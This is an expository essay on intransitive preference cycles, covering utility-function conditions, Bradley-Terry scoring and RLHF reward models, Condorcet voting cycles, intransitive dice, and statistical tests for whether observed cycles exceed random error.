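# Preference cycles, from rock-paper-scissors to food choice, and the limits of utility functions

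## Preferences, utility functions and why a cycle has none

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise preferences that runs in a circle, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Economists and decision theorists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. No utility function fits a cycle. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn pairwise judgements into scores, whether the judgements come from diners, voters, laboratory animals or people who compare answers to train language models.

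*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone choosing a pizza who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. Each row of the table below shows how one throw fares against the throw heading each column.

| | paper | rock | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **paper** | ties | beats | loses |
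| **rock** | loses | ties | beats |
| **scissors** | beats | loses | ties |

The table also describes the pizza eater's preferences if onions replace paper, pineapple replaces rock and mushrooms replace scissors. The pizza preferences sound confused, though the same cycle seems normal in the game. Yudkowsky describes a series of trades that would leave the pizza eater with the same slice and a penny less. He also points out that no numerical scores for the three toppings can match all three preferences.

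### The conditions for a utility function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison: a person rates one thing above another. Indifference is the case in which the person rates the two as equally good. It helps to fold both into one relation and call a "at least as good as" b when the person either prefers a or is indifferent. Two conditions on this relation do most of the work in the theory:

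- Completeness: for any a and b, either a is at least as good as b, or b is at least as good as a, or both.
- Transitivity: if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

Transitivity in this sense also covers strict preference, so someone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c, which the pizza eater does not do.

In *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, the economist Rubinstein describes preferences as a completed questionnaire. It has one question for every pair of options x and y, with three possible answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I am indifferent. Nine options require thirty-six questions. A utility function u represents the same answers with nine numbers, one for each option, so that u(a) > u(b) exactly when the person prefers a to b, and u(a) = u(b) exactly when the person is indifferent. The numbers need not measure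 pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists did think of utility as a measure of pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should settle for the order of the options.

A utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states the theorem for countable sets too, which covers toppings, dice, candidates and written answers. Uncountable sets need a further condition. The proof for finite sets is short.

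If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can be built by counting. The utility u(a) is the number of options in the set, including a itself, that a is at least as good as. If a is at least as good as b, then by transitivity a is also at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as. Every option counted for b is therefore also counted for a, so u(a) is at least u(b). If the person is indifferent between a and b, the same argument also works in the other direction, so the two utilities are equal. If the person strictly prefers a, then a is counted for itself but not for b, so u(a) > u(b). Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases. For someone who ranks onions first, pineapple second and mushrooms last, the utilities are 3, 2 and 1.

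Conversely, if a utility function exists, the preferences it represents must be complete and transitive. They are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. They are transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers. The pizza eater's preferences therefore have no utility function. They would require u(onions) > u(pineapple), u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) and u(mushrooms) > u(onions). Together these imply u(onions) > u(onions), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

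Applied to the cycle, the counting recipe gives every topping a 2, for itself and the one topping it beats. Equal numbers would mean indifference, but the person is not indifferent about any of the three pairs. The recipe fails at the step where a's count had to contain b's. Onions beat pineapple, but their count doesn't include mushrooms, which pineapple's does.

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced by 100, 7 and −4, or by any other strictly increasing transformation, because a utility function of this kind represents only the order of the options. Assuming that preferences form a ranking is a stronger claim than it may seem. Three yes-or-no comparisons among three toppings can come out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. With nine options and no ties, only about five in every million possible sets of answers are rankings.

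### Gaps and thresholds

Two other failures look like cycles in a spreadsheet and differ from them in what they leave intact.

A missing preference, or gap, is the lack of any judgement about how two things compare, whereas indifference is a judgement that they are equally good. Rubinstein's questionnaire has no box for "I have no opinion" or "they are incomparable", and he points out that leaving out those options is already an assumption. *Preferences* sorts gaps by how they could be filled. Some come from a lack of information or reflection, and there is one right way to fill them. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing to settle which. Still others may never be filled. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps do no harm, since someone who knows that she likes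 one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the other four.

Incomplete preferences have no utility function in the full sense, because numerical scores would make every pair of options comparable. But if the strict preferences over a finite set contain no cycle, the missing comparisons can always be filled in to make a complete ranking (Rubinstein sets the proof as an exercise). Scores based on that ranking are higher for every preferred option, though a higher score no longer proves a preference. If the preferences contain a cycle, even this one-way representation is impossible, by the same one-line contradiction as before.

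Forcing people to choose can make missing preferences look like a cycle. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple and has no view on mushrooms. If a form requires an answer to every question, they may choose pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions. Their answers then form a cycle that isn't in their actual preferences.

The second failure is indifference that does not carry over. A coffee drinker cannot tell 7 grams of sugar from 8, or 8 from 9, but can tell 7 from 9 and prefers 9. An ordinary utility function cannot fit these preferences, because it would need u(7) = u(8) and u(8) = u(9), but also u(9) > u(7). The mathematical psychologist Luce (1956) built a theory of such imperfect discrimination in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*.

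Adding a threshold solves this problem. Let the utility of a cup be its grams of sugar, and say that the drinker prefers one cup to another only when its utility is more than 1.5 higher. The differences between 7 and 8 grams and between 8 and 9 are then too small to produce a preference, but the difference between 7 and 9 is large enough, as required. For a finite set of options, a constant threshold exists when the preferences are complete and meet two other conditions. First, if a beats b and b beats c, then any fourth option d must either lose to a or beat c, because a and c are more than two thresholds apart and d cannot be within one threshold of both. Second, if a beats b and c beats d, then a beats d or c beats b.

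Adding a threshold does not give the pizza eater a utility function. Each of the three preferences would need a positive difference in utility, but the differences u(onions) − u(pineapple), u(pineapple) − u(mushrooms) and u(mushrooms) − u(onions) sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The argument still holds if the threshold varies from pair to pair. On a finite set, preferences can be represented by a utility function with a variable threshold exactly when they contain no cycles. The coffee drinker's preferences contain none, so they can be represented this way.

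Cases like the coffee one can easily become genuine cycles, though. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that has 1,001 settings, from off to agony. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, a change he can barely feel, and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He prefers to advance at every step, yet at the top he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. The payments create the cycle, because without them the small steps would only be a long version of the coffee case.

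Rubinstein gave 458 students a classroom questionnaire about nine travel packages, which differed in city, price, food and lodging. Only 57 students (12%) answered without any intransitivity, and the median student violated transitivity in seven of the 84 possible triples of packages. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Every student was indifferent between those two, but a quarter of them broke transitivity when they compared each with a weekend in Rome. Rubinstein's count includes failures of indifference as well as of strict preference. The two kinds need separate counts, because the 88% of students who gave intransitive answers did not all necessarily have preference cycles.

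### Preferences as probabilities

People offered the same two options twice do not always make the same choice, so Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, defined preference by frequency. The choice probability p(a,b) is the share of occasions on which a person chooses a when offered only a and b, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. Option a counts as at least as good as b when p(a,b) is at least one half.

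Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are each at least one half, so is p(a,c). Completeness always holds, since p(a,b) and p(b,a) cannot both be below one half. The theorem about finite sets therefore still applies, and numbers that rank the options by which one the person chooses more often exist exactly when weak stochastic transitivity holds. Someone who chooses onions over pineapple six times in ten, pineapple over mushrooms six times in ten, and mushrooms over onions six times in ten violates it. Tversky argued that inconsistency alone cannot explain such a violation. This is true of the underlying probabilities, but a short run of observed choices can show a cycle by chance.

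Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same condition, p(a,c) be at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c). If a is somewhat better than b and b somewhat better than c, then a against c should be the easiest choice of the three, but often it isn't. In Tversky's experiment on gambles, one Harvard undergraduate chose a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 over an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75 on 75% of occasions. He chose the second gamble over a 9 in 24 chance of winning $4.50 on 85%, and the first over the third on 70%. These three shares satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one. Each is based on only twenty choices, so the gap between 70% and 85% is three choices and proves little by itself. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of findings in which the strong condition fails but a moderate version,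 between the strong and the weak, still holds.

The strong condition matters because the most common scoring model implies it. In the Bradley-Terry model each option has a score s, and the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores, through the logistic function:

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b))))

If onions score 2, pineapple 1 and mushrooms 0, the model predicts that the person takes onions over pineapple 73% of the time, pineapple over mushrooms 73% of the time, and onions over mushrooms 88% of the time. The score gap between onions and mushrooms is the sum of the other two gaps, so the probability for that pair can never be the smallest of the three. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but doubling the scores raises the probability of taking onions over pineapple to 88%. Bradley-Terry scores therefore indicate how reliably one option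 wins, unlike the earlier ranking numbers.

Bradley-Terry scores also require much more than the absence of cycles. In the model, the odds multiply along a chain. Tversky's student had odds of 3 to 1 on the first pair of gambles and 17 to 3 on the second, which together would imply 17 to 1, or 94%, on the third pair. He chose the first gamble in that pair 70% of the time. A utility function can rank these three gambles, but Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce all three shares exactly. The model also rules out cycles, because a choice probability exceeds one half only when the first score is higher, though a fitting program will still return scores for cyclic data.

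### Reward models

A reward model is a learned function that gives each answer of a language model a single score, and developers usually fit it to human comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model scores each answer given the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher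 than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The claim that a reward model should recover a utility function assumes that one exists, meaning a true scoring of answers from which the human choice probabilities follow by the Bradley-Terry formula. If it does, and the comparisons are plentiful and the model flexible enough, the fitted scores approach the true ones, up to a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine. Raheja and Pochhi list transitivity among the assumptions and state flatly that human preferences violate it in practice, when different attributes decide different comparisons, but they don't report how often this happens. Where the judgements form a cycle, no true scoring exists, so more data of the same kind cannot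 help the reward model recover one.

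## Identify the source of the cycle: a game, a group or one chooser

The pizza eater's preferences fit the same table as rock-paper-scissors, but the table shows what a person prefers in the first case and which throw wins in the second. A player can have a utility function even though the wins form a cycle, and so can every voter in a group whose votes form one. So before asking what is wrong with someone's preferences, it helps to check that the cycle is in those preferences.

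### Winning and preferring

A rock-paper-scissors player has ordinary preferences, with winning better than drawing and drawing better than losing. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 represent them. The value of a throw depends on what the opponent is likely to do. Suppose the player expects the opponent to throw paper with probability P, rock with probability R and scissors with probability S. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected utility is R − S. Similarly, the expected utility of rock is S − P, and that of scissors is P − R.

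Against an opponent who throws rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, paper is worth 0.1, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. The player prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors, and paper to scissors, even though scissors beats paper. Other beliefs about the opponent can change the ranking but cannot create a cycle, because three numbers can always be put in order. If the opponent throws all three equally often, which is the optimal strategy in game theory, every throw is worth 0 and the player is indifferent.

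A common objection to using rock-paper-scissors as an example of intransitive preference is that the game involves no such preference. This is correct for the ordinary game, because a player's preference between paper and rock depends on what they expect the opponent to play.

But a small change to the rules makes the choices cycle. Suppose a referee offers the player two throws, and the opponent gets the one the player doesn't take. The player will take paper over rock, rock over scissors, and scissors over paper. Anyone who saw only the offers and the choices would record a cycle, yet any other choice would lose. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss games of this form in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* and point out that people rarely play them because they are too easy. Real games either assign the first choice fairly, as chess players do when they draw for colours, or make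 both players choose at the same time from the full set.

The player's choices cycle because the payoff from a throw depends on the throw the player turned down, which is left for the opponent. Paper wins if the opponent is left with rock and loses if the opponent is left with scissors. The player always prefers winning to losing, and this fixed preference produces cyclic choices because paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. The fact that the player faced a different offer each time is not enough to excuse the cycle, since every test of transitivity presents a, b and c in three different pairs.

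The game is therefore a good model of choice when an option's value depends on what it has to beat, as in a bet on a race between two runners. This is also true, to a degree, when someone chooses clothes mainly to be the best-dressed person in the room. The game is a bad model of the pizza eater's choice, because a slice with onions tastes the same whichever slice is left on the counter.

Chess positions can form a less trivial cycle. In *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, Poddiakov describes four positions he composed, two for White and two for Black. A player should choose the first over the second, the second over the third, the third over the fourth, and the fourth over the first. No rating that gives each position a single number could guide all four choices, even though the player only wants to win.

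### Dice and the probable-winner rule

With dice, it is possible to see exactly how the cycle depends on what the chooser is trying to get. Take these three:

- a: 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9
- b: 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8
- c: 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7

Every number appears twice, so each die has three equally likely results and any two dice have nine equally likely combinations. The table shows a's roll minus b's roll for each combination.

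| | b rolls 1 | b rolls 6 | b rolls 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a rolls 2** | +1 | −4 | −6 |
| **a rolls 4** | +3 | −2 | −4 |
| **a rolls 9** | +8 | +3 | +1 |

Five of the nine numbers are positive, so a beats b with probability 5/9. Die b beats c with the same probability, because 6 is higher than 3 and 5, and 8 is higher than 3, 5 and 7. Die c also beats a with probability 5/9, because 3 is higher than 2, and 5 and 7 are each higher than 2 and 4.

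All three dice nevertheless average 5. In the table, die a's five wins over b add up to 16 points, and so do its four losses. Die a beats b more often than not, but its average loss is larger than its average win.

Suppose a casino pays a dollar for each point on the die. A person who maximises the average payment is indifferent among all three dice. Now suppose the same person picks one of two dice, an opponent gets the other, and the casino pays $10 to whoever rolls higher. The person should take a over b, b over c, and c over a. Taking the other die in any pair lowers the chance of winning from 5/9 to 4/9. These choices follow what might be called the probable-winner rule, which selects the option more likely to turn out better than the other.

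Poddiakov calls dice like these objectively intransitive and argues that the mistake is to choose among them as if they had a ranking. He cites a teacher, Howard, whose students bet money on the assumption that one die in such a set must be the best. Poddiakov is right about the $10 game, but the cycle comes from comparing the dice by which rolls higher more often, and other ways of comparing them don't produce a cycle. For example, suppose a player gets a dollar per point and is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of the dollars. That player ranks c first, a second and b third, with average utilities of 2.20, 2.14 and 2.09. Even in the $10 game, the cycle disappears if the opponent always rolls c, because b then wins with probability 5/9 and a with only 4/9.

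The rule can matter outside a casino. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give the example of a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking a portfolio that outperforms the alternatives over the next year. There are three independent portfolios:

- a pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- b pays $3 million for certain.
- c pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

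Portfolio a beats b with probability 2/3, and b beats c with probability 2/3, but c beats a with probability 5/9, so it would be a mistake to infer from transitivity that a is the better choice over c. Portfolio c wins whenever it pays $5 million (probability 1/3), and also when it pays $2 million and a pays only $1 million (probability 2/9). The cycle comes from the broker's bonus. All three portfolios average $3 million, so the investors who own the money have no reason, on average returns, to care which one the broker picks. According to Butler and Pogrebna, the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybuła showed in 1959 that such cycles were possible, and that with three independent options, the least likely of the three wins can have a probability of up to about 62%.

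It is less clear whether following the rule is ever reasonable without a prize for winning. The statistician Blyth (1972) imagined a person choosing between apple, blueberry and cherry pie, whose tastiness varies. If apple is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple, he asked why the person's choices shouldn't follow the same cycle. Pratt replied that year that the cycle shows a weakness in the rule and is no reason to give up transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth in principle, because people may maximise whatever they like, but they doubt that anyone chooses pie this way. Most people would rather have a delicious pie that is the second best available than a horrible one that is the best available.

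It seems right to distinguish between betting and eating. A bettor loses nothing by ignoring the size of a win, because the prize is fixed. Someone who eats the pie gets all of its taste, so a rule that counts a slight improvement the same as an enormous one ignores most of what matters to them.

### A group in which nobody has the cycle

Majority voting can produce a cycle even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in the eighteenth century. The smallest example has three voters.

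| | voter 1 | voter 2 | voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first** | a | b | c |
| **second** | b | c | a |
| **third** | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each vote is 2 to 1, and the majorities form a Condorcet cycle even though each voter has a utility function. Each majority is a different pair of voters, and no voter holds all three majority preferences.

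Cycles also occur in real elections. In the 2021 vote for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis City Council, more voters ranked Yusra Arab above Cam Gordon than the other way round, more ranked Gordon above Robin Wonsley, and more ranked Wonsley above Arab. The voters filled in ranked ballots, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the cycle must have come from adding the ballots together.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit say that societies can hardly have preferences, and that the cycle is therefore a property of majority rule. They also observe that people tolerate cycles much more in groups than in individuals. They cite the decision theorist Fishburn, who argued in 1970 that transitivity is unreasonable to demand of group choices because it conflicts with majority rule.

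It can be hard to classify a choice as a group's or an individual's, however. In one of Bar-Hillel and Margalit's examples, a person who knows nothing about computers consults several consumer magazines before buying one. Most of the magazines rate model a above b, most rate b above c, and most rate c above a. If the buyer follows the majority each time, one person's choices form a cycle, but the cycle comes from the magazines' disagreement. In another example, a panel of doctors votes on the treatment of one patient. Several people judge, but only one person's welfare is at stake, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that such a panel should perhaps meet the stricter standard for individuals.

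### The same table in one head

A single chooser can reproduce the Condorcet cycle by treating criteria as voters. Suppose someone is choosing among a burger, salmon and lentils, and cares about taste, health and price.

| | taste | health | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **best** | burger | salmon | lentils |
| **middle** | salmon | lentils | burger |
| **worst** | lentils | burger | salmon |

A person who always picks the food that wins on more criteria might choose a burger over salmon for taste and price, salmon over lentils for taste and health, and lentils over the burger for health and price. Each criterion ranks the foods consistently, but the choices form a cycle because the person counts how many criteria favour each food and ignores by how much.

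Suppose the same person scores each food out of ten. The burger gets 9 for taste, 3 for health and 6 for price. Salmon gets 7, 7 and 3, and lentils get 2, 5 and 8. The order on each criterion is the same as before, so counting still gives a cycle. Adding the scores ranks the burger first with 18, salmon second with 17 and lentils third with 15. The two methods disagree about lentils and the burger because lentils win on health and price by 2 points each but lose on taste by 7.

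A single formula covers both methods. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the scores of option a on the three criteria, and let the case for a over b be

f(a₁ − b₁) + f(a₂ − b₂) + f(a₃ − b₃)

The person chooses a when the sum is positive. If f leaves each difference as it is, the sum equals the total for a minus the total for b, and the totals are a utility function. If f turns every positive difference into 1 and every negative difference into −1, the sum is the number of criteria that favor a minus the number that favor b. This version describes majority rule if voters replace the criteria, and the probable-winner rule if equally likely outcomes replace them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit use the formula for choices by criteria and by groups. Citing a proof by Tversky, they note that such rules can produce cycles when f is not proportional to the difference. They class the probable-winner rule separately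 because an option's value under that rule depends on the option it is compared with, but Butler and Pogrebna describe the rule as an extreme case of the same formula.

Requiring a bigger majority of criteria doesn't prevent cycles, even if an option must win on eleven criteria out of twelve to be preferred. Suppose twelve options are arranged in a circle, and each of twelve criteria ranks them clockwise from a different starting point. Each option then beats its clockwise neighbour on every criterion except the one that starts with that neighbour, so the preferences form a cycle in which every win is eleven to one.

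Do people actually choose by counting criteria? May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this with choices between marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth:

| | intelligence | looks | wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
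| **a** | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| **b** | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| **c** | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The partners follow the same pattern as the food table, with a first on intelligence, b first on looks and c first on wealth. Seventeen of the students (27%) gave cyclic answers. All seventeen chose a over b, b over c, and c over a, the direction expected if they chose whichever partner was better on more criteria. The other 45 gave a ranking, 21 of them by intelligence.

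Seventeen students giving cyclic answers is weak evidence by itself, because about fifteen or sixteen of the 62 would have done the same if they had all tossed a coin for every pair. The direction of the cycles is better evidence, because coin-tossers would have cycled both ways about equally often. It isn't conclusive, since a student who meant to rank by intelligence but slipped on the choice between a and c would have produced the same cycle. But if such slips explained all seventeen cycles, then 17 of the 38 students ranking by intelligence must have slipped on the pair where the difference in intelligence was largest, which is hard to believe. Counting criteria, or something close to it, is a better explanation for at least some of the cycles.

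May went much further and concluded that utility theory cannot even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations. An informal experiment with imaginary spouses doesn't support that, since nearly three quarters of the students gave a ranking. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think such cycles are hard to produce reliably because people can weigh one criterion against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that their choices form a cycle.

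### Questions that tell the sources apart

It is most useful to know who made each comparison. If the same people judged all three pairs, checking each person's answers for cycles is enough. If everyone's answers form a ranking, the cycle comes from pooling them. Often the data do not allow this check. For example, a company that collects comparisons of a language model's answers may show each labeller only one of the three pairs, or may not record who judged what. A majority cycle in such data could come from labellers who disagree, from labellers who each have cyclic preferences, or from both.

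If the cycle belongs to one person, the next question is whether an opponent, or anything else, makes the value of a choice depend on the rejected option. One test is to hold the competing option fixed. A person who takes a over b, b over c, and c over a in the $10 dice game will rank the dice when asked which they would like to roll against c.

The opponent can also be imaginary. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles on an event with three equally likely outcomes. Across those outcomes, gamble a pays $100, $200 or $300, b pays $300, $100 or $200, and c pays $200, $300 or $100. All three give the same chances of the same prizes, so someone who cares only about the money should be indifferent. But a pays $100 more than b in two outcomes and $200 less in the third, and the same is true of b against c and c against a. A person who compares what they won with what they would have won,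 and who cares more about two leads of $100 than one deficit of $200, will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. The gamble they turned down takes the place of the opponent. One way to detect this is to ask whether they would still want to know how the other gamble turned out.

When there is no opponent, asking the person for the reason behind each choice helps, because the criterion may be changing from pair to pair. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the example of a committee member who must award a scholarship and has two grades for each student. Student a has an A in English and a B in maths, b has a B in English and an A in history, and c has an A in maths and a B in history. Each pair of students has one subject in common, and a 1974 experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy found that people give more weight to information available for both options. The committee member therefore judges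 each pair by the shared subject, and prefers a to b for English, b to c for history, and c to a for maths.

A threshold can have the same effect. Suppose an employer hires the candidate with the higher IQ, unless the scores are within three points, in which case experience decides. Candidate a has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, b has 117 and three years, and c has 119 and none. The employer prefers a to b and b to c on experience, but c to a on IQ. The employer can apply this rule without a mistake, so a cycle does not show that the chooser was careless. Asking for each student's grade in the missing subject would remove the reason for the committee member's cycle, but the employer already has all the information the rule uses and would have to change the rule to avoid the cycle.

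## Test whether the cycle is more than random error

The employer who hires by IQ and experience follows a fixed rule, so three choices are enough to show the cycle. Most choosers are less consistent. When Butler and Pogrebna showed students the same pair of lotteries twice, the students picked the same lottery both times only 68% of the time. People who change their answers this often will produce some cycles by chance, even if they have a ranking, so it makes sense to rule out chance before looking for a deeper explanation.

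### Why one pass is not enough

Two of the eight possible patterns of answers about a, b and c are cycles, so a person who tosses a coin for every pair cycles in 25% of passes through the three pairs. A person with a clear ranking cycles less often, but can still cycle by chance. Suppose a person ranks a first, b second and c third, and usually chooses accordingly, with p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.8 and p(a,c) = 0.9. The chance that they choose a over b, b over c, and c over a is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 6.4%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 3.6%. This person therefore cycles in 10% of passes, even though their choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

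If the same person faces each pair five times and the researcher takes the majority answer for each pair, random error produces a cycle only about 1% of the time. The basic procedure is therefore to offer every pair to the same person many times. Researchers usually put other questions between the repeats and swap the order of the options, so that people don't answer from memory. Each person's choices should be analysed separately, because the pooled choices of several people can form a Condorcet cycle.

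Someone who chooses by tossing a coin will still show a cycle of majorities a quarter of the time, whether each pair is repeated 5 times or 501 times, so the researcher also has to check whether each majority is large enough to trust. One cautious rule is to accept a cycle only if each of its three majorities would be unlikely to come from a coin. With 20 repeats, that means at least 15 out of 20 on every pair, because a coin gives 15 or more heads about 2% of the time but 14 or more about 6% of the time.

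This rule rarely detects a cycle that isn't real, but it misses many that are. If a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a with probability 0.7 each, the rule detects the cycle only 7% of the time with 20 repeats of each pair, and about 98% of the time with 100 repeats. A small experiment that finds no significant cycles is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### What each test can rule out

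The rule above tests weak stochastic transitivity. A significant violation rules out a person with one fixed ranking who chooses the higher-ranked option of each pair at least half the time, but not a person whose ranking changes.

Suppose someone ranks three options abc on a third of occasions, bca on another third and cab on the rest. This is the three-voter example with moods in place of voters. The person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a with probability 2/3 each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though their ranking is transitive at every moment.

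Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) therefore favoured a different test, the triangle inequality:

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1

Since p(a,c) = 1 − p(c,a), this is equivalent to p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so a mixture of rankings can satisfy at most two on average. The person with changing moods has a sum of exactly 2 and passes, but the person with 0.7 for each pair in the cycle has a sum of 2.1 and fails, so changing between rankings cannot explain the second person's choices.

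The triangle inequality is also an imperfect test, because random error alone can violate it. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person with the fixed ranking abc who makes a mistake 5% of the time on the first two pairs and 25% of the time when choosing between a and c. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which is too high for any mixture of rankings, even though this person's ranking never changes. The table compares the three people described so far with a fourth, who holds a preference cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half.

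| Chooser | p(a,b), p(b,c), p(c,a) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches evenly among abc, bca and cab | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | fails | passes |
| Chooses round the cycle with probability 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | fails | fails |
| Always ranks abc, with unequal error rates | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25 | passes | fails |
| Switches evenly between two opposite cycles | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | passes | passes |

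The last person never has a ranking and passes both tests.

Failing both tests is more informative than failing only one. Suppose errors are less common than correct choices, and equally common whichever option the person currently prefers. Such errors pull every choice probability towards one half. The person who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 70% of the time, must therefore truly prefer the first option in each pair at least 70% of the time. These true shares sum to at least 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. So changing rankings combined with errors of this kind cannot explain the person's choices.

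A researcher would need about 400 repeats of each pair to have an 80% chance of telling a sum of 2.1 apart from 2. This figure, like the earlier ones, assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent and that the probabilities stay the same throughout. Regenwetter and colleagues' tests make the same assumption, but *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) cites evidence that real choices systematically violate it.

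Birnbaum also objects, more basically, that both tests look only at the share of choices for each pair and ignore which answers a person gives together. For the person with changing moods, a third of passes are cycles if the mood changes before every choice, but none are if it changes only between passes. The choice probabilities are 2/3 in both cases, so neither test can distinguish them.

His alternative, the true and error model, uses whole patterns of answers. It assumes that each person has a true preference on every pair and keeps it while answering the questions twice. These preferences may form a cycle. Each pair has its own error rate, of at most one half. If that rate is e, a person gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so the share of reversed choices determines the error rate. For example, if people reverse 32% of their choices on a pair, the error rate is 20%.

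With three pairs, two passes give 64 possible combinations of answers. The researcher estimates the error rates, and the share of people with each of the eight true patterns, that best fit the observed counts. To test transitivity, the researcher then sets the shares of both cyclic patterns to zero and checks how much worse the fit becomes. Unlike the other two tests, this one estimates how common cyclic preferences are. It assumes that each person's true preferences stay the same across both passes, so someone whose mood changes before every choice does not fit the model.

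Birnbaum's 2020 analysis pools many people, so it can estimate the share who hold a cycle without identifying them. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) presents a version for a single person, which estimates how much of the time that person truly holds each set of preferences.

### Tversky's gambles

The dispute over whether people really have preference cycles goes back to Tversky's 1969 experiments. He used a series of gambles, each offering slightly less money than the one before but a slightly better chance of winning it. Someone with a threshold rule like the employer's, choosing the larger prize unless the chances differ noticeably, will prefer each gamble to the next but may prefer the last to the first. Tversky reported that some people's choices violated weak stochastic transitivity.

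Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed his data and argued that they were compatible with transitive preferences plus noise. This is unsurprising, because with twenty choices per pair, chance can easily produce a majority of 12 or 13, and a cycle is only as well supported as its weakest majority. Regenwetter and colleagues then offered another transitive explanation, in which the person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next. *Risky decision making* (2016) cites three later studies, including theirs, that failed to replicate earlier intransitive behaviour, and adds that few people in the new studies made the choices that a rule like Tversky's predicts.

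Tversky's experiment was too small to settle whether his subjects' preferences were transitive, and the effect was hard to replicate.

### Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries

Butler and Pogrebna thought earlier experiments had found few cycles because nobody knew which options would produce them. They designed eleven sets of three lotteries, using the probable-winner rule as a guide, and gave them to 100 students at the University of Warwick. Each student chose from every pair in two separate rounds, and played one randomly drawn question for real money. This set produced the most cycles:

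- a pays £10 for certain.
- b pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- c pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

Excluding one control set, 26.5% of the students' passes were cycles. Butler and Pogrebna compare this with a benchmark of 5%, but that is too low, because choosing by coin toss would make 25% of passes cycles. The overall rate is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences.

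The repeated cycles are much better evidence. Students gave the same cycle in both rounds in 11.7% of cases, whereas students tossing coins would do so in about 3%. Students who had a ranking but made errors might do so even less often. The 68% agreement between rounds implies an error rate of about 20%, and at that rate on every pair, they would repeat the same cycle less than 2% of the time. The 51 students who reversed ten or fewer of their choices also averaged more cycles than the other 49 (6.2 versus 4.6, out of a possible 20). If errors were causing the cycles, the less consistent students should have had more of them.

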